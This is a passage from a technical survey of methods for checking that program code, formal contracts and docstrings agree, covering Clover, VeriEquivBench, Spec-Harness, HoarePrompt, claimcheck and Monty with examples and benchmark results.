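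One of the weak postconditions belongs to a function that should report whether a number is a perfect square. When the function returns false, the contract guarantees only that the number doesn't equal any square smaller than itself. This is true of every number, so a function that always returned false would meet the contract. The code is correct, so the flaw would matter only if someone changed the code later or relied on the contract.

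The other program, which should report whether one list appears inside another, is worse. Its postcondition has the form `true <== (...)`, meaning that the condition in the parentheses implies "true". Any condition implies "true", so the contract holds whatever the function returns. The `true` is probably a mistake for `result`. As printed in the paper, the code also has a bug that this contract allows. It sets `result` to true when it finds a match, but its last line sets `result` to false regardless, so the function returns false for every pair of lists.

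### Other languages and models

Sun and colleagues wrote 41 correct programs for Verus, a verifier for part of Rust. Clover accepted 32 at k = 1 and 36 at k = 10. The five programs rejected at k = 10 all failed doc2anno, as did most of the rejected Dafny programs. The researchers did not test altered Verus programs, so the result shows that Clover can recognize correct Rust code but does not show whether it would reject faulty code.

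The Clover paper also reports a test with CodeLlama-34b, an open model from Meta, in place of GPT-4. Clover then accepted only two of the 60 correct Dafny programs. CodeLlama reconstructed a matching contract for two programs and matching code from the docstring for two. The method's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the model. Here too, the paper gives no results for altered programs, so we do not know whether Clover would have accepted any with the weaker model.

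All these results come from models that were current in 2023. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a run of all six checks with a newer model, although researchers still use the benchmark for narrower tests. *claimcheck* (2026) takes its Dafny examples from CloverBench, and *DafnyPro* (2026) uses Clover's programs to test how well models write loop invariants and assertions.

A newer model would probably accept more of the correct programs, since most of GPT-4's wrong rejections came from invalid Dafny. The effect on faulty programs is harder to predict. A newer model should catch more omissions by comparing docstrings better, but if it rarely failed at reconstruction, it would also lose the accidental rejections that helped keep GPT-4's wrong acceptances at zero.

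## Checking the code against its contract and its docstring

Code and contract agree fully when the contract permits exactly the results that the code returns. A Dafny proof shows that the contract permits everything the code returns (soundness), but not that it excludes everything else (completeness). *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write contracts, uses these terms and notes this limit of Dafny.

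Clover's completeness test, anno-complete, accepted most of the deliberately weakened contracts in CloverBench. Its result depends on what code GPT-4 happens to write, a problem that a proof of completeness avoids.

### Proving that only one result is possible

Let P(x) stand for the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) for the postconditions on that input and a result y. The contract fixes the output if this formula holds:

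```
for all x, y1, y2:
  P(x) and Q(x, y1) and Q(x, y2)  ==>  y1 = y2
```

In words, no permitted input has two different acceptable results. Suppose the verifier has also proved that the code meets the contract, and let f(x) be what the code returns. Then Q(x, f(x)) holds for every permitted x. If Q(x, y) also holds for some value y, the formula implies that y = f(x). So for each permitted input, the contract allows only the result that the code returns.

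For the array maximum, the formula becomes a short lemma:

```
lemma OneMaximum(a: array<int>, y1: int, y2: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> y1 >= a[j]
  requires exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && y1 == a[j]
  requires forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> y2 >= a[j]
  requires exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && y2 == a[j]
  ensures y1 == y2
{
}
```

This is essentially the lemma in Debian's example file, which Dafny proves without help. If either postcondition is missing, one array is enough to disprove the formula:

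| Postconditions in the contract | Two acceptable results for [3, 9, 4] | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| bound and membership | none (only 9) | holds |
| bound only | 9 and 10 | fails |
| membership only | 3 and 9 | fails |

This check needs no language model or test inputs. It covers every array, but Dafny may fail to prove a true formula.

The formula also does not test whether the precondition is too restrictive. If the contract required the array to have exactly one element, the membership postcondition alone would fix the result, and the weak contract would pass. In the extreme case, `requires false` permits no input, so any postcondition satisfies the formula and Dafny verifies any code. Someone has to check separately that the precondition admits the inputs that matter.

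*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to C programs. The tool writes a small test program that calls a function twice with the same input and asserts that the two results are equal. When a verifier reaches a function call, it uses only the function's contract, not its code, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows only one result for that input. If the proof fails, a language model uses the verifier's counterexample to choose which postcondition to strengthen.

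### Searching for a second result

Looking for a counterexample sometimes takes less work than attempting a proof. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, a system that works in Lean, a proof language in which automatic solvers settle fewer formulas than in Dafny. LeetProof starts from a test input with a known correct output, then tries random alternatives and small changes to that output, such as adding to a number or deleting a list element. If the contract accepts any of these altered outputs, it is too weak.

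One of their examples is a function that should report whether an array is a rotated version of a sorted one. A draft contract required that *if* the result is true, the array has this property. For [1, 2, 3] the correct answer is true, but the search found that the contract also accepts false. A function that always returned false would have met the contract for every array. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this.

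Feng and colleagues ran this search on two published collections of Lean problems whose contracts were supposed to be correct. With some help from an automated prover, they found defects in 16 of 189 problems in the VERINA collection. The search alone found 18 defects in the 161 problems of the CLEVER collection. Most of the faulty contracts were too weak. The search took nine minutes to find 13 of the VERINA defects, while checking the contracts with the automated prover took about eight hours.

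However, finding no second result proves little, because the search covers only the inputs in the tests. It also misses contracts that are too strict on untested inputs. Three contracts that LeetProof itself wrote had this fault and passed.

Requiring a single result is also wrong for some functions. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) gives the example of a function that returns the common elements of two arrays. If the order doesn't matter, [4, 5] and [5, 4] are both correct, and a good contract permits both. The paper's other objection is that a yes-or-no test gives no credit to a strong contract with one small gap. The requirement can also make contracts worse. Two of the 188 contracts that LeetProof wrote for VERINA made the answer unique by adding a rule nobody had asked for, such as a way to break ties.

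### VeriEquivBench's equivalence score

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, turn two-way agreement into a score for programs written by language models. A program earns the equivalence score if Dafny proves both that the code meets the contract and that the contract determines what the code returns. For the second proof, a script generates a checking method. Here is their example, with the variables renamed, for a function `Max` that returns the larger of two integers, but whose contract guarantees only that the result is at least `a`:

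```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var candidate: int := *;
  assume candidate >= a;
  var actual := Max(a, b);
  assert candidate == actual;
}
```

The first line of the body gives `candidate` an arbitrary value, and the `assume` line restricts it to values that the contract allows. The method then calls the real function and asserts that the result equals `candidate`. For `a = 3` and `b = 5`, the contract allows `candidate` to be 3, but the function returns 5, so Dafny rejects the assertion and the program doesn't get the score.

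The proof of this assertion does not use the code of `Max`, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as proving that the contract implies the code. Dafny treats the call like any other and assumes only that `actual` meets the contract. The assertion is therefore the unique-output formula again, with `candidate` and `actual` as y1 and y2. Only the other proof uses the code, and it shows that the code's result is one the contract permits.

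Of the benchmark's 2,389 problems, 2,174 come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Claude invented the other 215 from random combinations of topics, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Each problem has a description, code in Python and Dafny, tests, and two contracts. The more detailed contract usually doesn't verify, while the one that verifies is incomplete. Only 161 problems have a contract that received the equivalence score, which indicates how hard it is to write such a contract for a program of this size.

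Zeng and colleagues gave models four attempts at each problem. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.81% of CloverBench but none of the newly invented problems, even though it wrote Dafny without syntax errors for 73.79% of them. GPT-5 earned the equivalence score most often, for 2.65% of the problems, but many of those programs were simplified and did not do what the description asked. Much stronger models have since come out, so the percentages are out of date. GPT-5's few successes are still instructive because a simplified program is easier to describe exactly than a correct one.

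The researchers also applied the score to older collections. In DafnySynthesis, 76.22% of the programs passed, compared with 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench, and they conclude that many of the supplied contracts are too weak. Some certainly are, including the contract for the perfect-square function, which failed. Sun and colleagues had already found that this contract allowed the function to return false every time.

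Other rejections seem to come from faults in the check. One involves a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. According to Zeng and colleagues, its contract is ambiguous because it doesn't require the array's length to stay the same, and the program passed once they added this condition. But the length of a Dafny array can never change, so the contract was already complete without it. The rejection probably came from how the script represents a modified array.

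A third kind of rejection concerns results that don't matter. A method that looks for the first odd number in an array returns two values, `found` and `index`. Its original contract left `index` unspecified when there is no odd number, reasonably, since no caller should use it then. To earn the score, Zeng and colleagues added a postcondition that `index` must equal the array's length in that case, because that is where the code's loop stops. The new contract is tighter, but it forbids an equally good implementation that returns −1.

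### What Spec-Harness measures beyond a verifier pass

A yes-or-no score does not show which part of a contract needs work. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) measure the preconditions and postconditions of Java contracts separately. One of their examples is a method that switches the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A model wrote a contract for it whose precondition admits only characters from "A" to "z" in the standard character order. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so "b" could become "Q".

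The verifier accepted this contract, although it has two faults that need opposite repairs. The postcondition must become stronger, and the precondition must become weaker, because the method also works for characters such as "+". Spec-Harness reports four scores, each of which identifies a different fault:

| Score | What it counts | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| post-correctness | correct outputs that the contract accepts | a postcondition is wrong |
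| post-completeness | altered outputs that the contract rejects | the postconditions are too weak |
| pre-correctness | valid inputs that the precondition admits | the precondition is too strict |
| pre-completeness | inputs that crash the code and that the precondition excludes | the precondition is too permissive |

To compute the postcondition scores, Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output. It then uses the verifier to attempt two proofs, one that the contract accepts this pair and one that the contract rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the pair doesn't count, so a contract loses no points merely because the solver failed to find a proof.

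For whole numbers, the altered outputs are the correct result plus or minus 1 or 2, and 0. For the maximum of the array [3, 9, 4], these are 7, 8, 10, 11 and 0. The contract with only the bound postcondition rejects 7, 8 and 0 but accepts 10 and 11, so it scores 3 out of 5. The contract with only the membership postcondition rejects all five because none of them is in the array, so it gets a perfect score on this input even though it would accept 3 or 4. The input [8, 9] would reveal the gap, since 8 is both an altered output and an element. The scores show where a contract is weak, but a perfect score is weaker evidence than a proof that the result is unique.

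Misu and colleagues scored nearly 15,000 contracts that a verifier had already accepted. Six language models wrote most of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of these contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition, and another few per cent came with code that the model had changed. Only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 on both post-correctness and post-completeness.

The tool with the best verification rate did worst on these scores. Houdini, which fills in templates and deletes any clause that the verifier disproves, produced verified contracts for 94.2% of the 120 methods in one benchmark, but only 2% of the methods received a contract that reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores. A verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini kept contradictory ones. Across both benchmarks in the study, 90.7% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition also had preconditions that excluded every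 valid input, which has the same effect as `requires false`.

The scores are approximate. When two experienced Java programmers rated 100 contracts as adequate or not, the 0.75 threshold matched their ratings on 67. Most mismatches came from contracts whose preconditions excluded valid inputs.

A model can also use the scores while it writes. With access to Spec-Harness, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached the threshold on 75% of the methods in the same benchmark, up from 60%. On a harder set, the share rose from 25% to 41%. Anthropic's Claude Code improved less. The share of its contracts that verified on the first benchmark fell from 86% to 74%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

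### Contracts that restate the code

Spec-Harness gets its "correct" outputs by running a reference version of the method. If that version has a bug, the highest score goes to a contract that describes the buggy behavior. The unique-output proof and the equivalence score have the same limitation, because they too compare the contract only with the code.

Suppose the code for the array maximum looks only at the two ends of the array, and its contract repeats the calculation:

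```
method MaxArray(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m == (if a[0] >= a[a.Length - 1] then a[0] else a[a.Length - 1])
{
  if a[0] >= a[a.Length - 1] { m := a[0]; }
  else { m := a[a.Length - 1]; }
}
```

The code meets this contract, which permits exactly one result for every array. The program would earn the equivalence score, and its contract would reject every altered output in Spec-Harness. Yet the program returns 4 for [3, 9, 4]. A contract can copy almost any program this way, using a recursive function to reproduce a loop, and it will then agree with the code whatever the code does.

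In a real example from Zeng and colleagues, the task is to count the ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. The generated code starts with 1 and doubles it once for each player after the first. The contract gives the result as 2^(n−1) for n players. The contract matches the code exactly, but both count the possible outcomes of a fixed bracket instead of the ways to arrange the players. The code had passed 85% of the tests that a model wrote for the problem.

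Some researchers try to prevent such contracts by restricting how a model writes them. *AuXSpec* (2026) instructs the model that a postcondition must state what a correct output is without producing one. The result may not stand alone on one side of an equation whose other side computes it. This rule would exclude the contract above, but not the following version of it:

```
  ensures m >= a[0] && m >= a[a.Length - 1]
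  ensures m == a[0] || m == a[a.Length - 1]
```

These postconditions describe the result without calculating it, as the correct contract does, but they describe the wrong function. Although the rule makes copying harder, and contracts in this style are easier for people to read, only the docstring or the user can show that the function should have considered the whole array. This problem also arises in practice, because models that see faulty code often write contracts that match it.

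### Comparing the outputs of code and docstring

Most programs have no contract, only code and comments, and researchers were looking for conflicts between the two long before language models could write them. In 2007, Tan, Yuan and colleagues presented iComment, a tool that extracted simple rules from comments, such as which lock a caller must hold, and checked whether the code obeyed them. It found 60 conflicts in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. Of these, 33 were bugs in the code and 27 were bad comments, so a conflict alone gave little indication of which side was wrong. Recent detectors use language models and are not limited to a few kinds of rule. *CCISolver* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to find comments that no longer match a method and then rewrite them.

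Clover's doc2code check looks for such conflicts by comparing outputs on five inputs. Sun and colleagues call this comparison imprecise, and a small example shows why. Suppose the docstring says "Returns the number of different values in the array". A model writes a correct function from it. The original code instead counts groups of equal neighbours, which gives the right answer only if equal values always stand next to each other. A tester might choose the first five inputs in this table:

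| Input | Different values | Groups of equal neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | 0 | 0 |
| [4] | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 3, 3] | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 6, 7, 8] | 4 | 4 |
| [1, 2, 1] | 2 | 3 |

The five inputs look varied, since they include an empty array, a single-element array, and arrays with and without repeated values. Both functions give the same answers on all five and differ only on the sixth input.

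More inputs help, but how many we need depends on how often the functions differ. If they differ on a fraction q of the inputs we draw from, then n independent random inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − q)^n. For q = 10%, five inputs miss it 59% of the time, and we need 29 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. For q = 1%, five inputs miss it 95% of the time, and we need 299 inputs for the same 95% chance of finding it.

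How we draw the inputs also matters. If we filled ten-element arrays with random numbers between one and a million, only about one array in 22,000 would contain a repeated value. Both functions return 10 for all the others, so even thousands of tests would probably miss the difference. With numbers between one and five, we would see it almost immediately. Useful inputs have to include cases where a plausible mistake would show, so we need some idea of what the mistake might be.

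### Round-trip correctness

The comparison can also start from the code alone. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) have a model describe a piece of code in plain language and then write new code from the description. The round trip succeeds if the new code behaves like the original, for example by passing the same tests. This measures how good a model is without requiring people to write a description for every piece of code. The scores correlated strongly with the models' results on established programming benchmarks.

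A successful round trip tells us much less about whether the program is correct. The faulty function from the last example would pass, because a good model would describe it as counting groups of equal neighbours and then write code that does exactly that. This shows that the model understood the function, but, as with a contract that restates the code, nobody has compared the function with what it was supposed to do. To test the program, we also have to compare the model's description with the original docstring, as Clover does in code2doc.

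### Describing the code one step at a time

In code2doc, GPT-4 reads a whole function and describes it in one go. It can easily describe what the code seems intended to do and miss a small mistake. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds the description gradually. It borrows a method from program verification that starts from the precondition and derives, after each statement, the most precise account of what must now be true. A language model writes these accounts in plain language instead of logic.

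HoarePrompt first has the model extract a precondition from the requirement, such as "xs is a list of integers". The model then works through the code from top to bottom, one statement or small group of statements at a time. At each step, it receives a description of the program's state before that code runs and writes one of the state after. If the code returns early when the list is empty, for example, the next description adds that the list is not empty. At an `if` statement, the model describes the two branches separately and then merges the results. Finally, HoarePrompt inserts the main descriptions into the program as comments and prompts the model to judge whether the annotated program meets the requirement.

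Loops are the hardest part, as they are for a verifier. HoarePrompt has the model describe the state after each of the first three passes, then gives it those descriptions as examples when asking it to describe the complete loop. In one test program, a loop computes the smallest difference between the first element of a list and any other element. When asked directly, the model described this as the smallest difference between neighbouring elements. It made the same mistake when given an example of one pass, but was correct when given three.

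Bouras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a function that should find the largest product of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Because one line has the wrong indentation, the code updates its best result only once, after the loop has finished, instead of on every pass. For [2, 3, 0, 1] it therefore misses the product 2 × 3 = 6. They asked four models to judge this function, with and without the descriptions, and collected 60 answers from each model in each condition:

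| Model | Found the bug without descriptions | Found the bug with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-70B | 30 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 7 of 60 |

This is a single bug, and all four models date from 2024, so a current model might well find it unaided. Bouras and colleagues also ran a larger test on solutions to programming competition problems, some of which contained real human mistakes. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing. HoarePrompt's coefficient was 61% higher than that of a model asked to reason step by step, and 106% higher than that of a method that judged programs with model-written tests. Its treatment of loops accounted for a 26% improvement. HoarePrompt also used more computation, since it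 calls the model many times for each program.

Unlike a comparison of outputs, this method doesn't depend on choosing the right inputs. For the function that counts groups of equal neighbours, a correct description of the loop would contradict the docstring even if nobody had thought to test [1, 2, 1]. But no verifier checks the descriptions. If the model misreads one statement, the mistake carries over into every later description, and the final verdict may be based on one that doesn't match the code.

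## Checking the contract against the docstring

A verifier can compare code with a contract because both have an exact meaning. A docstring doesn't, so no tool can prove that it agrees with the code or the contract. A checker can at least run the code and check its outputs against the docstring. A contract describes outputs without computing them, so the contract and the docstring are the hardest of the three pairs to compare.

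A docstring can also fit more than one contract, as with the earlier request to remove duplicates from a list. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) point out in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* that people use "positive" to mean either above zero or not negative. If a docstring asks for a positive number, `x > 0` and `x >= 0` are both reasonable contracts.

Clover's strictest check is doc2anno, in which a model writes a new contract from the docstring and Dafny compares it with the original. This works only if the model can write a faithful contract. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, using contracts for the Rust verifier Verus. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a contract that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for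 51.1%. The difficulty was often in writing the contract rather than solving the problem. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty contracts, it solved 153 in Python.

Results also varied between attempts. In three attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once on 75.6% of the problems, but all three times on only 34.8%. These figures imply that when one attempt succeeded, another attempt at the same problem succeeded about 76% of the time. A single run of doc2anno with this model would therefore reject about a quarter of the correct contracts for such problems, even if the verifier could decide every equivalence. Many systems skip the second contract and have a language model make the comparison.

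### Showing one model both texts

The simplest design is a direct judge, a model that receives the docstring and the contract together and labels them consistent or inconsistent. To measure how often the judge is wrong, researchers need another way to identify faulty contracts. Agarwal and colleagues built such a method, which, like Spec-Harness, tests each contract on examples of valid and invalid inputs and of correct and wrong outputs.

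Many of the examples come from Codeforces "hacks", in which contestants try to break one another's programs by submitting difficult inputs. If the site rejects an input as invalid, that input becomes a test for the precondition. If the input is valid and the attacked program answers it wrongly, the wrong answer becomes a test for the postconditions. Without invalid inputs and wrong outputs in the tests, GPT-5.3-Codex would have succeeded on 76.6% of the problems instead of 57.8%.

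A Verus contract is a formula for a verifier and does not normally run. So for each example, the evaluator first uses Verus to try the same two proofs as in Spec-Harness, one that the contract accepts the example and one that it rejects it. If both proofs fail, the evaluator compiles the contract into ordinary Rust code and runs it.

In one problem, a program must split the numbers in a range into pairs that have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's contract required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. In another, the program must find four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. The model defined a formula for comparing these ratios but never used it in the postcondition, so the contract accepted any rectangle. Someone who saw the formula could easily assume that the contract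 was complete.

Agarwal and colleagues then had GPT-5.3-Codex act as a direct judge of its own contracts. For each one it received the problem, a few examples and the contract. These are the results for the 527 contracts that compiled:

| | Passed all tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted the contract | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected the contract | 26 | 142 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 faulty contracts, or about a quarter. Keeping only the contracts it accepted would still lower the share of faulty ones from 36% to 14%. The judge had also written the contracts, so a different model might have missed fewer. Some of the 336 contracts that passed the tests may also be faulty, because the tests are finite.

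*claimcheck* suggests that direct judges also miss mistakes because, having just read the docstring, they expect to find the same requirement in the contract. After reading "Returns the largest value in the array a", for example, a model may notice a postcondition about the largest value and overlook that nothing requires the result to be in the array. We could tell the model to ignore the docstring while it reads the contract, but it might not do so.

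### Translating the contract blind

The claimcheck tool separates reading the contract from judging it, and uses one model call for each:

1. A translator receives only the contract and describes in plain language what it guarantees. This is the back-translation.
2. A judge receives the docstring and the back-translation, but not the contract, and decides whether they express the same guarantee. If they differ, it names the difference.

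One of the test cases is a function called `remove_front`. Its docstring asks for the array without its front element. Its contract requires the input array `a` to have at least one element, and its only postcondition says what the whole result, `c[..]`, must equal:

```
  ensures c[..] == a[0..a.Length - 1]
```

In Dafny, `a[0..a.Length - 1]` means the elements from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. For [3, 9, 4], the contract therefore requires [3, 9], while the docstring specifies [9, 4]. The correct expression is `a[1..]`. Someone who knows what the function should do could easily miss the mistake, because the contract looks much like the correct one. The translator did not have that knowledge and described the result as all elements except the last. The judge then only had to detect that the two texts differ in which element is removed.

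Clover's anno2doc check works the same way, but claimcheck gives both models more guidance. The translator is told to leave out structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation. The judge receives a list of rewrites that preserve meaning, such as merging two `ensures` lines into one with "and", and a list of common mismatches, such as a wrong constant or a missing condition. The judge was originally told to be strict and to prefer reporting a mismatch, but is now simply asked whether the guarantees are the same.

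### Why the test includes harmless rewrites

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a plain-language requirement and a formal statement, each labeled as matching or not. Of these, 362 are Dafny pairs from CloverBench. In the other 2,872, the requirement is a problem from a mathematics competition and the formal statement is a theorem statement in one of three proof languages: Lean, Isabelle or Rocq.

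Researchers usually create mismatched pairs by introducing errors into correct ones. A judge that can recognize the edited statements by their odd style can then get a perfect score by rejecting them and accepting the rest, without comparing any meanings.

To block this shortcut, the researchers added 1,029 controls, edited statements with the same meaning as the originals. For a function that swaps two integers, one control merges the two postconditions into one. A damaged version of the same contract adds a precondition requiring the first integer to be 0. Both look edited, but only the damaged version is wrong. Controls make up more than half of the 1,854 matching pairs, so a judge that rejected every edit would do badly.

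Each control has to preserve the meaning of its original, which is easy to get wrong. Dafny proved that each of the 118 Dafny controls was equivalent to its original, and Lean proved the same for the Lean controls. The Isabelle and Rocq controls use only rules that are valid for any statement P, such as replacing P with "not not P".

An earlier version of claimcheck's prompts included the name of each test case, such as `abs__C1`, which revealed how the researchers had altered it. The direct judge's prompt did not include the name, so the comparison was meaningless. The researchers removed the names from claimcheck's prompts and replaced those results.

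### What the blind translation gained

*claimcheck* measures accuracy by macro recall, the average of two rates:

```
macro recall = (share of matching pairs accepted
                + share of mismatched pairs rejected) / 2
```

On the Dafny pairs, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the matching pairs and rejected 94.5% of the mismatched ones, for a macro recall (the average of the two rates) of 93.1%. A judge that accepted every pair would score 50%.

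The researchers compared this with two direct judges. One received only the requirement and the formal statement. The other also received claimcheck's lists of harmless rewrites and kinds of mismatch, to separate the value of that information from the value of the translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the translating and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the judging. The scores are in per cent:

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
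|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Direct judge with the lists | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck, if the judge also sees the formal statement | 91.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

For Dafny, more than half of Claimcheck's improvement over the plain direct judge came from the lists, which anyone can add to a prompt. The remaining 4.2 points amount to 15 fewer mistakes on the 362 pairs, since Claimcheck corrected 24 errors made by the direct judge with the lists and made nine new ones.

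Most of the gain came from fewer wrong rejections. With the lists, the direct judge rejected about 14% of the matching Dafny pairs, compared with 8% for claimcheck. Wrong acceptances in Dafny were 7.7% for the direct judge and 5.5% for claimcheck, but in Lean they were 4.1% and 11.6%. Claimcheck still scored higher in Lean because macro recall gives both errors equal weight. The direct judge would have been the better choice in Lean for a user who cares mainly about keeping faulty statements out.

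Two further experiments support hiding the requirement from a reader of the contract. Showing the translator the requirement lowered macro recall on Dafny from 93.1% to 90.1%. Across the four languages, the share of mismatches that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while it accepted at least as many matching pairs as before. This would happen if the translator wrote what the requirement asked for instead of what the formal statement guaranteed. Showing the judge the formal statement also lowered the score, by 1.4 points on Dafny and up to 4.5 elsewhere.

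The benefit depends on the judge. The researchers repeated the test with three other models, using the version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formal statement. For Dafny, the macro recall was:

| Judge | Direct | Direct with the lists | claimcheck (judge sees the contract) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
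| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, the translation added nothing once the prompt contained the lists. The fully blind version might have done slightly better, as it did with Claude, but there is little room for improvement. A single call to Gemini scored higher than claimcheck's two calls with the Claude models, so choosing a better judge helped more than adding a translator.

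These scores probably overstate how well either design would work on contracts that models write in practice. The plain direct judge missed about 12% of the mismatched Dafny pairs, whereas the judge in *Verus-SpecGym* missed 25.7% of the faulty contracts. Besides the different models and prompts, CloverBench contains short textbook functions with planted mistakes, while the Codeforces contracts are longer and contain mistakes that a model made on its own. Many of claimcheck's mathematical mismatches are also especially easy to catch, since 92% of the Isabelle mismatches state the opposite of the original.

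### An experiment that the direct judge won

Yu and colleagues compared the same two designs a year earlier in *Mathesis* (2025) and got the opposite result. According to *claimcheck*, back-translation scored an F1 of 0.65 and the direct judge scored 0.85. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a checker's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds.

The experiments differ in their test data, models and metrics. Yu and colleagues used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled, so the mistakes occurred naturally. They used a single model, DeepSeek-V3, for every step, while claimcheck combined two newer models and gave them detailed lists. The scores are not directly comparable because F1, unlike macro recall, depends on how many of the test cases are correct.

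The paper on claimcheck emphasizes that its controls prevent a judge from scoring well by detecting edits. The controls improve on earlier tests, but edit detection doesn't explain why back-translation lost to the direct judge in *Mathesis*, because nobody had planted edits in those statements.

More likely, the extra translation step added errors. If DeepSeek-V3 translated a correct statement badly, the judge would see a mismatch that wasn't there. Even a good translation words the requirement differently, and a judge without a list of harmless differences may treat that as a change in meaning. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. *Mathesis* has more realistic mistakes, while claimcheck has newer models and includes program contracts, so neither result settles the question for contracts that current models write.

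### Comparing clause by clause

Liu and colleagues ran into this sensitivity to wording while developing Monty, a tool that turns plain-language statements about Java methods into contracts. They first used a model to judge whether a back-translation was equivalent to the original, but models treated small differences in phrasing as mismatches. Monty now has the judging model split both texts into clauses and match them. Every clause of the original must appear in the back-translation, and the back-translation must not add unrelated ones.

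The judge checks the parts that affect meaning, such as conditions, ranges, comparisons, and words like "all" and "or". It may overlook small, reasonable additions, such as an explicit range for an index. It then gives a score from −1 (complete contradiction) to 1 (perfect match). Monty repeats this eight times and accepts a contract if the average score is at least 0.6.

The main example is a method that inserts an element into a list. If the index is valid, the element must be at that index afterwards. A list with three elements has positions 0 to 2, but index 3 is also valid because inserting there adds the element at the end. One candidate contract covered only the indices below the list's size. The judge detected the missing case in the back-translation, and the candidate's average of 0.525 was too low.

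Another candidate received a perfect score even though it was faulty. It compared the two elements with a Java operation that crashes if the element is `null`, Java's value for "no object". The back-translation said only that the two elements were equal, so the judge could not detect the problem. Monty found it by running the contract on generated inputs. A blind translation can hide a mistake because a plain-language description may be less precise than the contract.

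To compare Monty's method with simpler ones, Liu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores separated correct contracts from faulty ones. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct contract scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The open model GPT-oss produced these results:

| Method | Judge also sees information about the method | AUC |
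|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | yes | 0.622 |
| Back-translation, one overall comparison | no | 0.610 |
| Back-translation, does each text imply the other? | no | 0.608 |
| Back-translation, clause by clause | no | 0.618 |
| Back-translation, clause by clause | yes | 0.659 |

Comparing clauses made almost no difference by itself. The score rose only when the judge also received the method's parameters and documentation, and Liu and colleagues did not test the simpler back-translations with that information. Monty's full approach did best overall, but on the 39 human-written requirements it scored 0.664, compared with 0.737 for asking whether each text implied the other.

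None of these scores is high enough for a user to rely on the comparison alone. On the largest collection of requirements, 85.3% of GPT-oss's first attempts were correct, compared with 88.1% of the contracts that scored at least 0.6. Monty as a whole reached 92.8%, because it also tests the contracts and, in a few cases, asks the user about a concrete example.

### Formalizing the requirement twice

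The comparison of two plain-language texts still depends on a model's judgment. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, replace it with a proof. Barrett was also one of Clover's developers, but this study deals with laws instead of programs. It covers 227 rules from Texas, 150 about traffic and 77 about hunting, fishing and wildlife. The method has four steps:

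1. A model writes the rule as a logical formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into plain language without seeing the rule.
3. The model writes a second formula from this translation, without seeing the first.
4. An SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The two formulas must use the same vocabulary, or the solver cannot compare them. The researchers therefore prepared a list of basic terms for each area of law, such as a vehicle's speed or whether it is on a given road, and included it in every prompt. Clover avoids a similar problem by forbidding helper functions.

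The solver compares the two formulas exactly, but it doesn't check either against the original rule, which is used only in the first step. If that step introduces a mistake or omits a condition, accurate later translations preserve the error, as they do in a round trip that starts from code. For example, the faulty contract for `remove_front` would pass because the back-translation and the second contract would both describe removing the last element. Claimcheck caught this mistake because its judge compares the back-translation with the docstring.

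Agreement is not sufficient for a faithful formula, as Amrollahi and colleagues point out. Strictly speaking, it isn't necessary either, although they say it is. If the second or third step goes wrong, the solver will report a difference even though the first formula is correct.

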